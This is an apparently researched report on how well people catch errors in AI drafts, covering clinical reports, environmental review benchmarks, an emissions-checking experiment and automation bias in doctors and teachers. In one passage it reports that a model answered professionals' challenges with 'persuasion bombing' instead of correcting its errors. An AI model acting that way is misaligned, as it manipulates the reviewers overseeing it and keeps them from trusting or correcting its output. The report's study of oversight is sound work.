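The US pharmaceutical company Merck includes human review in its figures for clinical study reports, which describe how a drug trial was run and what it found. Merck (2025) reported that its AI platform had cut the average time for a "fully human reviewed" first draft from 180 hours to 80. The platform can produce the unreviewed draft in as little as five minutes, so nearly all of the 80 hours must go on other work, such as preparing the inputs, checking and rewriting. Merck's saving of 56% is smaller than AutoIND's 97%, but it is a better guide to what AI drafting would save a company in practice.

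Merck also reported halving the number of errors in its drafts, in categories such as data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography. This is hard to interpret without a breakdown. If a draft used to have 30 typing errors and 10 wrong figures, and now has 10 of each, its errors have halved but its figures are no more reliable. Merck didn't say how it counted errors, how many reports it compared, or whether it counted before or after human review. McKinsey, the consultancy that developed the platform with Merck, gives the same figures without these details. The results are the companies' own, and both have an interest in presenting the project as a success.

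Resaro, an outside testing company, has tested iRAP, a tool for drafting clinical study reports at Merck (called MSD outside the United States and Canada). According to AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025), Resaro looked for unsupported, contradictory or missing information in a single report from a publicly available trial. A language model compared each passage with its source and flagged those that seemed wrong, and people then checked the flagged passages. The reviewers concluded that the model was generally reliable as a judge, but published no error rate.

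Resaro couldn't get the original trial protocol and results tables, so its testers reconstructed the source material from the finished report. This seriously limited what the test could find. If iRAP had copied a wrong number into both a table and the paragraph about it, the reconstructed source would have contained the same wrong number, and the report would have matched it. The testers could still find contradictions within the report, such as a paragraph that misdescribed a table.

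The human reviewers checked only the passages that the AI judge had flagged, so they could find out how often it raised false alarms but not how many errors it missed. To find that out, they would also have had to check some of the passages it had not flagged.

The test took about four weeks: two to get permission to use the data, one to extract it by hand, and one to run the tests and review the results. Computing costs were insignificant. A company that wants an outside check on its AI drafts would benefit from arranging access to the source documents first.

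Writers seem to remain responsible for the final text. At an industry conference in October 2025, a medical writing manager from the drug company Biogen said its writers use AI to draft clinical study reports but keep ownership of them (Craven, 2025, in *Convergence*). Zach Weingarden of TrialAssure, which sells software for this work, argued that drug companies should be able to identify which parts of a document AI wrote and a person reviewed. A record of this would let a second reviewer focus on unchecked passages, but it wouldn't show how carefully the first reviewer had read the others.

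### Environmental reviews, with AI judges first

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects, often in a long document called an environmental impact statement. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked with OpenAI to test how well AI can draft parts of these statements. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) describes the resulting benchmark of 102 tasks. In each task, the AI drafts a section that already exists in a published statement. The sections average 1,266 words and six reference documents.

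Nineteen experts with experience drafting such statements created the tasks. For each task, an expert wrote instructions and a scoring guide with criteria specific to that section. A section on land use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, had to give the right acreage and describe what the public could see of the site at night. Scores ran from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partly correct with moderate omissions and 4 meant mostly correct with minor ones.

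The researchers tested three coding agents, which are AI systems built for programming that can also search files, read documents and revise their own work. Each agent drafted every section five times, giving 1,530 drafts. Three AI models then scored each draft five times, producing nearly 23,000 scores, which would have been impractical for human graders.

Human experts graded a much smaller set of 75 drafts. The researchers sampled 25 tasks and used the AI scores to select each agent's best draft for each task. The expert who had written each task graded its drafts without knowing which agent had produced them. Because these experts were applying their own scoring guides, other experts regraded 33 of the drafts to check for bias. The outside experts were somewhat stricter about accuracy and more lenient about structure and references, but the researchers found no general inflation in the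 original grades.

| Coding agent | AI judges, accuracy (all drafts) | Experts, accuracy (selected drafts) | Experts, overall (selected drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3.47 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 2.62 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 2.92 | 3.06 | 3.19 |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable because the experts saw only the drafts that the AI judges scored highest, so the experts' grades are probably higher than a typical draft would get. The AI judges and the experts both ranked Claude Code first of the three, a result that is more convincing because OpenAI, which makes Codex CLI, took part in the project. For second place, the AI judges chose Codex CLI and the experts chose Gemini CLI. On individual drafts, an AI judge's overall score differed from the expert's by 0.5 to 0.9 points on average, which can be the difference between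 a draft that needs light editing and one with real gaps.

The AI judges scored the drafts higher for clarity than for accuracy, which was the main weakness. This is awkward for a reviewer, because a draft can read well and still contain wrong facts. The experts repeatedly found misplaced data and incorrect citations. Some of Codex CLI's drafts needed so much revision that writing the section without AI would have taken less effort.

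That may explain why the estimated time savings are modest. According to OpenAI (2026), the experts thought coding agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. The company also cautions that models may not point out incomplete, inconsistent or outdated source material unless told to. Published documents can be imperfect answer keys, even when experts choose them. When the team investigated apparent failures, it found that outdated references and weak scoring criteria had caused some of them, and it revised the scoring guides.

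Acharya and colleagues rated each section by how much effort it would take a person to write, and found that the agents' scores didn't fall as the effort increased. Under one AI judge, Claude Code's average rose from 3.82 on the easiest sections to 4.27 on the hardest. They suggest that harder tasks may come with clearer structure and more context. The human graders' impression was different. They found simpler sections such as air quality more consistently usable, and quality varied more where a section had to combine data from several places. The scores complicate the idea of giving the hardest sections to the most senior reviewers. Until the disagreement is resolved, an agency shouldn't assume that a section is safe to skim because a person would have found it easy to write.

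The tests used models from 2025, and the researchers note that more capable ones have since come out. Current models probably write better drafts. They would probably also do better than the versions of GPT-4 used in the emissions project and AutoIND.

DraftNEPABench is part of PermitAI, a programme that PNNL runs with funding from the Department of Energy. PermitAI's tools search past environmental reviews, sort public comments by subject, draft sections with citations, and check whether citations are up to date. PNNL says these tools support expert review and decisions rather than replace them. More than 200 federal evaluators were testing the search tool by August 2025, according to PNNL (2025). Acharya said in PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) that the drafting systems still need human oversight.

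The Department of Energy claims that PermitAI makes experts up to 50% more efficient. That figure is much higher than the 15% estimate for drafting, but it also covers research and handling public comments, and that work needs checking too. If the software files a comment about groundwater under traffic, the traffic expert may dismiss it as irrelevant, and the groundwater expert may never see it. Separately reviewing the comments assigned to each expert might not reveal the mistake.

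### Comparing the arrangements

The table includes tests of AI drafts as well as working review processes, because organisations could use either as a model for their own.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what | What sends a case to a further check | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMU and Bundesbank emissions data | Two non-experts, then up to four experts | The company's report and written rules | Different verdicts, or a flag for an unclear case | Not measured |
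| AutoIND study | One regulatory writer | Source studies and a scoring guide | No rule described | Not measured; the assessor scored unedited drafts |
| Merck's platform | Medical writers | Not specified | No rule described | No rate published; Merck reports half as many errors in drafts |
| Resaro's test of iRAP | An AI judge, then people | Source material reconstructed from the report | A flag from the AI judge | Not measured |
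| DraftNEPABench | Three AI judges, then experts | The published section and a scoring guide | Random choice of tasks, then the highest AI score | Not measured; nobody edited the drafts |

The emissions project's rule for involving an expert is the clearest and the easiest to copy. A company could have two junior employees check each AI-extracted figure and send any disagreement to its energy manager. However, it would have to pay for two checks of every figure, and could still miss an error if both employees made the same mistake.

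Resaro's arrangement is cheaper because people read only what the AI judge flags, but it relies on the judge to flag the right items. DraftNEPABench's method of choosing the best drafts for expert review makes sense in a study of what AI can achieve. It would be a poor model for routine review, because a company with limited expert time would want its experts to check the worst drafts. Some researchers would rather avoid most of the manual work. *Scope3Trace*, for instance, treats expert verification as too costly to scale and has software compare each extracted value with the source text.

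None of these organisations has published the share of errors that remained after its reviewers finished. The emissions project came closest to being able to calculate it, since it had experts, written rules and a record of every decision. It would also have needed to give the experts a random sample of the 83 reports they never saw, without showing them the earlier answers.

At a modest cost, a company could estimate how many errors its review misses by having an expert recheck a random sample of the figures that passed. If the expert checks 100 figures and finds no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the figures that passed are wrong, assuming that the expert is right and the errors are independent (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). That could still leave up to 30 wrong figures in a report with 1,000, so a company that needs more certainty has to check a larger sample.

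## How many wrong emissions figures do reviewers catch?

Reviewers catch about two thirds of wrong emissions figures, judging by an experiment that Beck and colleagues ran on emissions tables. Participants caught roughly four in five copying errors but fewer than one in three errors that broke a reporting rule. Beck and colleagues released the study as a preprint in September 2025 and published the final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

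### The set-up

The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant received £1.95 to review ten emissions tables. Each table appeared next to a single figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to decide whether the figure was correct.

In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. This "Wizard of Oz" design let them control which figures were wrong and how. They imitated errors that a language model had made in the emissions project by Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, and used that project's expert-checked values as the answer key.

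The same three tables always came first and didn't count towards the scores. The other seven followed in random order, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

The researchers also varied three features of the task at random, which produced eight groups of participants.

| Feature | Half of the participants | The other half | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three figures | All right | All wrong | Early impressions would affect later judgements |
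| Reporting an error | Click "Incorrect" | Click "Incorrect" and type the right figure | Typing would lead to fewer objections |
| Pay | The standard fee | The fee, plus £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | The bonus would raise accuracy |

The researchers publicly registered these predictions, which drew on earlier work about dependent verification in surveys. According to that work, checkers try to save effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, and go easier on sources they like.

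The researchers couldn't randomly assign people's attitudes toward AI, so they measured them with a six-question survey about AI and automation, which 3,187 people took. They waited a week before inviting these people to the table task, to keep the survey from influencing their answers, and didn't mention that the two were connected. Only 1,230 people came back, so the researchers filled the remaining places with new recruits. This meant they knew the attitudes of only 44% of the final participants.

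### One table as a participant saw it

One screen showed the emissions table of Jelmoli, the Swiss department store. A line at the top gave the AI's figure for the company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions, 533, and the reviewer had to say whether it was correct. The table had a unit column and columns for 2019 and 2020. Its rows listed total operational emissions and Scopes 1, 2 and 3, and a footnote explained what the company counted as Scope 3.

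Below the table, participants could choose "Correct" or "Incorrect", and those in the typing group also had a box for the correct figure. The rules on scope, coverage and units were at the bottom of the screen.

To check the suggested figure of 533, a participant had to compare it with the number in the Scope 3 row for 2020. The numbers match, the unit is right, and nothing in the table suggests that the figure covers only part of the company. A careful reader might hesitate because the row for total emissions also contains 533, but the suggested figure is right.

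For this table, the researchers could have created a wrong figure by changing a digit, giving 553, or by using the 2019 value, 869. A participant who looked at the correct cell would have caught either one, but would have needed more than that cell to catch a rule error, such as using a row that a footnote limits to the company's own buildings.

After three screens of instructions and two worked examples, participants spent an average of about nine minutes checking the tables. They averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others.

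### Which errors they caught

| Figure shown | Share of participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: altered digits | 82% |
| Wrong: value from another year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: breaks a reporting rule | 31% |
| Right, but only clear to someone who knows both Scope 2 methods (BlackBerry) | 21% |

Random guessing would have produced the right verdict half the time. Participants did much worse than that on the last two rows, so something in those tables led most of them to the same wrong conclusion. Agreement between two such reviewers would therefore be weak evidence that their verdict was right.

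Having the rules on the screen the whole time was clearly not enough, because participants had to notice that a rule applied to the table in question. In the BlackBerry case, the short definition of Scope 2 didn't help because it mentioned purchased electricity but not the two ways of counting it. According to MSCI's *The Promise and Limitations of AI in Climate Data*, companies don't specify which method they used for 47% of reported Scope 2 emissions. MSCI sells climate data, but its estimate gives some idea of how often reviewers may face this problem.

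The overall catch rate of 67% is calculated from these numbers, assuming that each of the four kinds of error (altered digits, wrong year, wrong scope and broken rule) appeared in one of the four wrong tables. The undercorrection rate is then 33%.

Given an overall accuracy of about 67%, the overcorrection rate (the share of correct figures that participants rejected) also works out to about 33%. Most of those rejections were of BlackBerry's figure. If that figure was one of the three correct ones, participants accepted about 90% of the other two, so the 33% rate should not be generalized to all correct figures.

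The number of errors left after review depends heavily on their type. If a report contained 50 wrong figures, reviewers would miss 9 at these rates if all 50 had altered digits, and 34 or 35 if all 50 broke a rule. Reviewers like these would therefore give little protection to a company whose AI system rarely miscopies a number but often picks one with the wrong coverage.

The order of the percentages is more reliable than their exact values. Thousands of people judged each table, but there were only ten tables, so the result for each kind of error is based on one or a few examples. Besides BlackBerry's, the table that people judged with notably low accuracy came from the airline JetBlue, and it was probably the one with the rule error. Another rule error might be much easier to spot. The researchers also chose the tables partly by whether earlier non-expert reviewers had agreed on them and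 judged them correctly, so the ten aren't a random sample of what companies publish.

An error counted as caught if the participant marked the figure as incorrect. Participants in the typing group could enter a wrong replacement and still be credited with catching the error. The study doesn't report how many of the typed figures were right, so participants may have fixed a smaller share of the errors than they caught.

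### Having to type the correction

Companies that build review screens have to decide whether reviewers can reject a figure with one click or must also enter the correct one. The experiment's result on this question is easy to misread.

Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures than those who only had to click, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. If typing made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

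In the abstract of the published version, Beck and colleagues say that participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but leave out the drop in needless rejections and the result on accuracy. Eckman, one of the four researchers, says in a summary on her website that extra effort made people accept more mistakes. These statements are accurate, but someone who read nothing else would probably think that typing made the reviews worse overall, which the accuracy scores don't support.

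The researchers also used a regression model to estimate the effect of each condition, adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took. In the preprint's version of this analysis, typing reduced both objections and needless rejections, but accuracy didn't change.

Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the full numbers for an earlier version of the model. Among participants who had no bonus and saw three right figures first, the estimated rise in undercorrection is small and not statistically significant. The model has separate terms for the other combinations of bonus and initial figures, so this estimate alone is not enough to reject the claim about wrong figures.

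On average across all the combinations, a participant who would otherwise accept 33% of wrong figures accepts about 38% when they have to type corrections, and one who would otherwise reject 33% of right figures rejects about 26%. The experiment had four wrong figures and three right ones, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the total number of mistakes.

| Claim about typed corrections | Raw comparison | Regression | Does it hold? |
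|---|---|---|---|
| Participants objected to fewer figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They accepted more wrong figures | Yes | Yes, on average across the groups | Yes, but the effect is modest |
| They rejected fewer right figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their accuracy changed | Up from 66% to 68% | No change | A small gain is possible, and there is no sign of a loss |

The adjustment for time may explain why the two methods give different results for accuracy. Beck notes that participants took longer when they had to type corrections, and the quickest participants were the least accurate. If typing helped partly by slowing people down, adjusting for time would remove that part of the benefit from the estimate. The researchers assigned the typing requirement at random, so the raw comparison better measures its total effect, although a difference of two percentage points is small.

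Beck and colleagues attribute the pattern to people saving effort, since accepting a figure takes one click and rejecting it takes more. This fits survey research showing that people learn to give answers that avoid follow-up questions. But the requirement may also have led participants to look for a better figure and, when they couldn't find one, drop an objection that was only a hunch. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

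Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether a company worries more about missed errors or needless queries. In a report with 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, the averages above imply that typing would leave about 19 errors instead of 17 and reduce needless queries from about 314 to 249. The BlackBerry table inflates the query counts, but the direction of the effect is clear. A company filing with an authority might well prefer answering 65 extra queries to submitting two more false figures. Beck and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by having one group judge the figures and another correct them, though they didn't test this.

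### Attitudes to AI

The half of the surveyed participants with less favourable views of AI objected more often. They accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones, and their overall accuracy was higher.

The difference is moderate. According to Beck's regression, if a participant with a below-median opinion of AI accepts 33% of wrong figures, a similar participant with a more favourable opinion accepts about 40%. In a report with 50 wrong figures, three or four more errors would get through.

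The researchers describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but Beck's table doesn't support this. From the same starting point of 33%, participants who took longer than the fastest quarter accepted only 20–22% of wrong figures. The gap between some ethnic groups was also larger than the gap between people with different views of AI. The study doesn't explain the ethnic differences, and they are no basis for choosing reviewers, but they do show that attitudes weren't clearly the most important factor. The preprint's later model divides attitudes into four levels instead of two, which could make their effect look larger, but the preprint still reports significant differences by ethnicity and age.

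The experiment can't establish the stronger claim in Eckman's summary, that who does the reviewing matters more than how the AI performs. It varied only the first three figures, and every participant then judged the same seven, so it didn't compare a good AI system with a bad one.

The sceptics' higher accuracy also depended on the unusually large number of errors. When more than half the figures are wrong, someone who objects readily will often be right. In a report where only 5% are wrong, the same habit would produce many more needless queries, and the sceptics would be slightly less accurate overall than people who like AI. They would still catch more errors, which is probably what a company wants.

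People who never took the survey were as inaccurate as the participants who liked AI most, even though this group should include both sceptics and enthusiasts and therefore score somewhere in between. The people who returned after a week may have been more careful for reasons unrelated to AI, or the later recruits may have differed in some other way. Either possibility makes it harder to treat attitudes as the cause. A company still has some reason to include a sceptic among its reviewers, but less reason to expect that making an enthusiastic employee more sceptical would improve that employee's checking.

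### Bonuses, first impressions and time

The bonus made no meaningful difference to any scores. Beck and colleagues suggest that the task's difficulty may have limited performance more than lack of effort, and a bonus can't help someone who has never heard of market-based emissions. The bonus was also small. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, an expected gain of 7.5 pence. The result is therefore weak evidence about a finance manager whose name is on the report, or whose job depends on it.

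It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. People who gave the same answer to all ten tables could have hidden an effect, but excluding them didn't change the main results. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a few correct figures at the start don't immediately make reviewers less careful.

However, the study doesn't mention any feedback after each answer. Without it, participants who missed the early errors would have had no way to know the AI was unreliable. Three tables are also a short introduction compared with the months of mostly correct output a company's staff might see. The researchers considered that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change.

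The fastest quarter of participants made more mistakes, while the other three quarters were about equally accurate. This explains why time spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy, even though the regression found that participants who took longer did better. Rushing seems to be harmful, but there is little sign that going from a normal pace to a slow one helps. The slower half also rejected more correct figures, perhaps because they looked until they found something to doubt. Since participants chose their own speed, some of these differences may reflect the kind of person who rushes.

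Review time did not help identify individual mistakes. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their verdict was right or wrong, and they took no longer to check wrong figures than right ones. A manager could use a log of these reviews to identify people who had hurried, but not to decide which of the other verdicts to recheck.

### Applying the rates to a company's report

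Every participant saw a figure attributed to AI, and no comparison group read the tables unaided, so nobody can tell how many of the missed errors were due to the suggestion. Someone looking for JetBlue's emissions without help might have picked the same wrong number. Some of the 69% who accepted the rule error may simply have misread the table, so they can't all be counted as cases of automation bias. A comparison group would also have shown whether the AI's correct answers helped people with the easier tables.

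The participants had completed a median of 523 online tasks on Prolific, but they weren't specialists in emissions reporting. An energy manager would probably recognise the two Scope 2 figures immediately. It's less clear that an energy manager would be better at spotting an altered digit, which takes attention more than knowledge.

Errors were also far more common than in a normal report, appearing in four or seven of the ten tables, depending on the participant's group. People may search less carefully when errors are rare, so catch rates could be lower in practice. The task was too brief to show whether people tire over a long day of checking, and the researchers couldn't look for a decline within those few minutes because the software didn't record the order of the tables.

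In other ways, the experiment made the job easier than it is at a company. The correct table was on the screen, so participants didn't have to search a 200-page report for it or wonder whether a later page contained a restated figure. They judged one number at a time and never had to check a sentence that explained why emissions had fallen. Every question was about a figure that was present, so the catch rates don't cover omissions.

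## Why do reviewers miss errors, and does expertise help?

The emissions experiment measured how many wrong figures people accept, but not why they accept them. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested some on professionals, mainly radiologists, family doctors and teachers. The table applies six explanations to the earlier example of a company whose Scope 1 emissions were 12,480 tonnes in 2025.

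| Explanation | How it could affect the report | Evidence with AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the suggested value | The draft gives 12,840, and the reviewer glances at 12,480 in the source and sees a match | Tested on teachers and radiologists |
| Complacency | After 300 correct figures, the reviewer stops opening the source | Mostly inferred |
| Rare errors | The reviewer expects to find nothing wrong and searches less | Inferred |
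| Fluent text | "Thanks to more efficient boilers" reads as well as the true sentences around it | Inferred, with an experiment planned |
| Omissions | Nothing in the draft points to the plant the company bought in March | Tested on radiologists, plus one case with family doctors |
| Reliance on other checkers | The preparer expects the energy manager to find mistakes, and the energy manager assumes the preparer has checked the source | Inferred |

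### Anchoring on the suggested answer

Anchoring means staying too close to a number already seen. Researchers have studied it in auditors since at least 1981, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026).

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. In one version, the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. In the other, the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then entered a new score.

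| Suggested score of 5 | Fair score | Average distance from fair score, "colleague" | Average distance from fair score, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. The teachers were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, although they could have found the right score by counting the correct answers. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored strongly on the suggestion. However, nobody scored the same exercises without a suggested score, so part of the gap may come from ordinary grading habits, such as giving credit for effort.

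The AI label made a smaller difference. When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI left more of the error in place. The estimated increase was 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, compared with about 14% in the simple averages. When the score was too lenient, the label had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

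Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harsh grading as a sign of competence. This explanation is shaky, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, and gave these ratings only after entering their own scores. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that teachers' distrust of AI didn't make them more vigilant. In the emissions experiment, by contrast, participants with less favourable views of AI caught more errors. Both findings could be true, since Megalokonomou was describing the teachers as a group, not comparing the sceptics among them with the enthusiasts.

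Nobody has tested whether the pattern for harsh scores extends to reporting. If it does, a reviewer might be slower to question an AI figure that makes the company look bad, because the figure seems cautious.

Reviewers can anchor on a person's work as well as an AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If a company replaced its AI system with a junior analyst, its reviewer would therefore still start from someone else's number.

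A reviewer can also reach the right view and then fail to act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right recommendation, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the trainees had read the evidence correctly. A similar failure in reporting would be an energy manager who notices that a column covers only Germany but leaves 7,200 tonnes in the draft, assuming there was a reason the system used that column.

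Asking the AI system about a doubtful figure may make things worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in AI output. The model responded with what the researchers called "persuasion bombing" instead of correcting the mistakes. A reviewer who checks the figure against the source page avoids having to argue with the model.

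### Complacency and rare errors

Reviewers may miss errors because they become complacent. If the last 300 figures were right, opening the source for the next one looks like a waste of time. This explanation is hard to test because most experiments last less than an hour.

An experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, comes closest for AI-written text. They recruited 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area, who each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained an error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

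- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages that contained four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

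Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A company would be wrong to treat edits to its own reports as evidence of a careful review, because a reviewer can improve the wording of a paragraph about boilers without checking whether the source mentions any.

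Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, though they also mention workload and the tendency to see what one expects. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every doctor saw the same share of faulty drafts. No comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so some doctors might have given the outdated vaccine advice anyway. With only 20 doctors and four errors, the percentages are imprecise, but a few careless individuals can't easily explain a result of 19 out of 20.

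The evidence on early impressions is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's first interactions with a system strongly shaped their later behaviour. In the emissions experiment, however, it made no difference whether the first three figures were right or wrong. An editorial quoted in Hall's (2026) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* warns that even experienced radiologists who have grown used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. A reporting team could face the same problem if its supplier switches to a new model between annual reports.

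Reviewers also keep looking for errors when they find them often, but after a morning without any, they have reason to expect none in the afternoon. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern in radiology, that an unusually high share of cancers in a set of images may change how readily radiologists flag an abnormality, without their noticing.

The experiments with professionals give little idea of how large this effect would be, because their material contained errors far more often than a good AI draft does. Errors appeared in 22% of the doctors' messages and in 30% to 50% of the cases in several of the medical experiments below. Every score the Greek teachers saw was wrong. A reviewer whose AI system gets 2% of its figures wrong checks about 50 figures for each error.

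### Fluent text and missing content

People often treat good writing as a sign of careful work, but a language model can write well about something it has got wrong. Reviewers may therefore miss errors in fluent AI text, though there is little evidence on this. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI text makes doctors more likely to accept errors. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would show experts the same AI analysis, with the same logical error, in more and less polished language. The researchers haven't published results yet.

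The evidence on why reviewers miss errors is indirect so far. According to a 2026 news summary, Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* analyzed almost 10,000 interactions with Claude and found that users checked facts and questioned the reasoning less when the output looked polished. This doesn't prove that polish made users less careful, because polished output may also have been better, or may have come at the end of a long exchange in which they had already done their checking.

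In a test by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, one AI model rated an audit as low risk, partly because the client had no significant history of misstatements. The model had no information about past misstatements. It also missed that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might point to weak controls. ICAEW concluded that such tools quickly produce a polished report but lack a human auditor's understanding of the business. A partner who read only that report would see a sensible argument for a low rating and none of the facts against it.

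Reviewers may also trust AI calculations without checking them. In an experiment described by Scientific American, people seldom verified AI answers to maths problems, even after a warning. Some said they had trusted AI's mathematical abilities from the start, and some blamed the time limit. In a report, reviewers who do the same could miss errors in totals and percentage changes.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has nothing to question. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, and found that most of the errors were omissions. Studies reported that about 3.5% of the sentences in a transcript had content missing from the notes, while about 1.5% of the sentences in the notes were invented. But the researchers judged 44% of the invented sentences serious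 enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions.

In Biro's experiment, the error in the draft for the child with ketoacidosis was an omission. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Most of that advice would be fine for a child who had one, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged what was missing.

The best experimental evidence comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the UK's National Health Service to examine 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something harmless.

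| Type of case | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy case that the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

The percentages are medians across the ten readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI failed to mark cancers, the share the readers found fell by nearly half. When it falsely marked healthy cases, the readers cleared more of them than they had without AI. A plausible reason is that experts can examine and reject a false mark, but nothing prompts them to look again when a mark is missing. All the readers worked without AI first, so any memory of the cases should have helped them on the second reading.

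The readers flagged fewer cases as suspicious when they had AI, which could also explain both rows, since flagging fewer cases would lower their score on cancers and raise it on healthy cases. The tool's design may have contributed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three false marks, to which the tool gave suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six readers wrongly flagged the case when working alone, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

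Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked slightly less thoroughly at the cancers the AI had missed, pausing 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the whole loss. Some readers probably looked at the right area and decided it was harmless.

Reporting software that highlights doubtful figures could have a similar effect. If it highlights eight of 200 figures, the reviewer will probably examine those eight and may accept the other 192 because they aren't highlighted.

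### Evidence that human review removes errors

O'Kane and colleagues also cite an encouraging result from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. Human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. An error counted as significant if it could plausibly affect a patient's future care.

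Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors in Massachusetts and Colorado dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own transcript of the recording.

| Version | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
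| Software's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The two reviews together removed more than 95% of the significant errors. This is a far better result than in Biro's experiment, and it comes from real work rather than a simulation.

The task was easier in several ways, though. The software made about seven errors per 100 words, so reviewers would have expected mistakes. Many of the errors were also obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial" or a patient driving an "Academy" instead of a Camry. A modern language model would rarely make either mistake. Some errors read smoothly and were closer to those in an AI-drafted report. For example, the software inserted a "no", which turned an observed bile duct obstruction into an absent one.

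One error that both reviews missed was the omission of "PRN", the abbreviation for "as needed", from a prescription for the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Without it, the instruction was to take the drug every four hours. By Zhou and colleagues' counts, 4.7% of missing words remained after both reviews, compared with 3.7% of other errors. The difference is consistent with omissions being harder to see, but it is small.

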